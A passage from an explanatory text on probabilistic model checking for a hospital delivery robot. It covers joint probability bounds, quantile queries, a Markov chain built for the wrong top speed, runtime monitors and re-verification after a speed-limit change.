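P≥0.98 [F<600 delivered].

The new formula requires at least 98% of trips to deliver in under 600 seconds. If the tool finds that the probability of doing so is 0.985, the joint probability is at least 0.985 − 0.0072 = 0.9778, instead of 0.5428. The manager should also keep the requirement on average delivery time, because the new formula doesn't limit how long the slowest 2% of trips take.

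If the hospital wants a figure that remains valid when the policy changes, it can calculate one from the requirements instead of the verdicts. With the original requirements, the joint probability is at least 1 − 300/600 − 0.01 = 0.49. With the new requirement, it is at least 0.98 − 0.01 = 0.97, and this holds for every later version of the policy that passes both checks.

If one chain contained both the collisions and the delivery times, a single query could replace the sum:

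P=? [¬collision U<600 delivered].

This returns the probability that the robot delivers in under 600 seconds without colliding on the way. With the figures above, it would lie between 0.9778 and 0.985, depending on how many trips with collisions are also slow.

A manager with no particular deadline in mind can ask for the shortest one that 98% of trips meet. Ummels and Baier (2013) study such questions, which they call quantile queries, in *Computing Quantiles in Markov Reward Models*. The running time of their algorithm depends on the size of the numbers in the model for Markov chains, and it can be exponential for models with open choices.

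*The Odds of Staying on Budget* (2014) shows how to answer a quantile query with a series of yes-or-no questions. The search needs a starting budget that is certain to be large enough. Up to rounding, the paper gives

k · n · (−ln(1 − p)/qⁿ + 1),

where k is the largest cost of a step, n the number of states, q the smallest nonzero probability and p the required probability. For a door that opens with probability 0.9 per try, k = 1, n = 2 and q = 0.1. With p = 0.99, the formula gives about 923 tries. Repeated halving then finds the true answer, 2 tries, in about ten questions. For a chain with 100 states and the same q, the starting budget has more than 100 digits, so in practice it makes more sense to start from a small guess and double it until it is enough.

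### A chain built for the wrong speed

Now suppose the insurer's team built its chain for a robot with a top speed of 1.2 m/s. The result is still 0.0072, and the other three verdicts stay the same.

A robot that brakes at a constant rate a from speed v travels v²/(2a) before it stops. Braking at 2 m/s², it needs 0.36 m to stop from 1.2 m/s and 0.5625 m from 1.5 m/s. If a visitor steps out 0.45 m in front of it, a robot driving at 1.2 m/s, as in the chain, stops in time, but one driving at 1.5 m/s is still moving at about 0.67 m/s when it reaches the visitor. The chain treats such encounters as near misses, so its collision rates are too low. The engineer's model has runs that reach 1.38 m/s, which the chain doesn't represent, so the insurer's verdict does not cover the policy.

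Most of the insurer's entries don't show this fault. The policy version matches the others, the steps last the correct one second, and the calculation is correct for the chain. The entry for the link, "collision rates are at least as high", is now false, but a reader would have to redo the argument to find out. The fault is visible only under assumptions, where the entry is now "top speed at most 1.2 m/s". The engineer's verdict supports a limit of 1.48 m/s, and nothing in the record supports 1.2 m/s.

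Software can make this comparison if the teams record the speeds as parameters. The chain covers speeds only up to 1.2 m/s, but the system allows up to 1.5 m/s, so Rajhans and Krogh's consistency check fails before anyone adds the probabilities.

A monitor on the robot could also detect the fault. In *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (2022), each software component has a contract, and engineers verify it with whatever method suits that component. The paper leaves formal links between the contracts and all these methods out of scope, but a tool called VANDA generates runtime monitors from the contracts as a safety net. The researchers tested the approach on a rover that inspects a nuclear storage facility. A similar monitor for the insurer's assumption would raise an alarm the first time the hospital robot exceeded 1.2 m/s, but the robot would already be operating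 in the hospital by then.

Without the insurer's verdict, the hospital has no guarantee about collisions, and the bound of 0.9928 drops to 0. The other three verdicts still hold because none depends on the insurer's. Zheng and colleagues want assurance evidence to record such dependencies, so that a change requires new work only on the parts it affects.

Suppose the insurer's team rebuilds the chain for 1.5 m/s and gets 0.0131. This exceeds 0.01, so the requirement fails. Scaling the old figure by the increase in braking distance, a factor of 1.5625, would have given about 0.0113. That is too low because the risk also depends on how often people step out at each distance.

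The hospital could instead lower the robot's top speed to 1.2 m/s, which would create version 8 of the policy. The record would then show what each team has to do.

| Party | Effect of a 1.2 m/s limit |
|---|---|
| Engineer | Must repeat the check; the highest sample may be at most 1.1 m/s |
| Insurer | The original chain now assumes the right speed; 0.0072 stands if the rest of the chain still fits |
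| Manager | An average of 1 m/s in corridors is still possible, but the team must confirm it |
| Nurses | Must repeat the check, because the robot may need more than 12 s to leave the isolation room |

Slowing the robot also affects the nurses' entry, which is easy to overlook because a slower robot seems safer. If the way out of the isolation room is 15 m long, the robot needs at least 12.5 seconds to leave at 1.2 m/s. A policy that lets it enter whenever the light will stay green for another 12 seconds could leave it inside under a red light. Version 8 must therefore require more remaining green time before entry, such as 14 seconds, and the nurses' team has to verify that policy before the hospital can combine the verdicts again.
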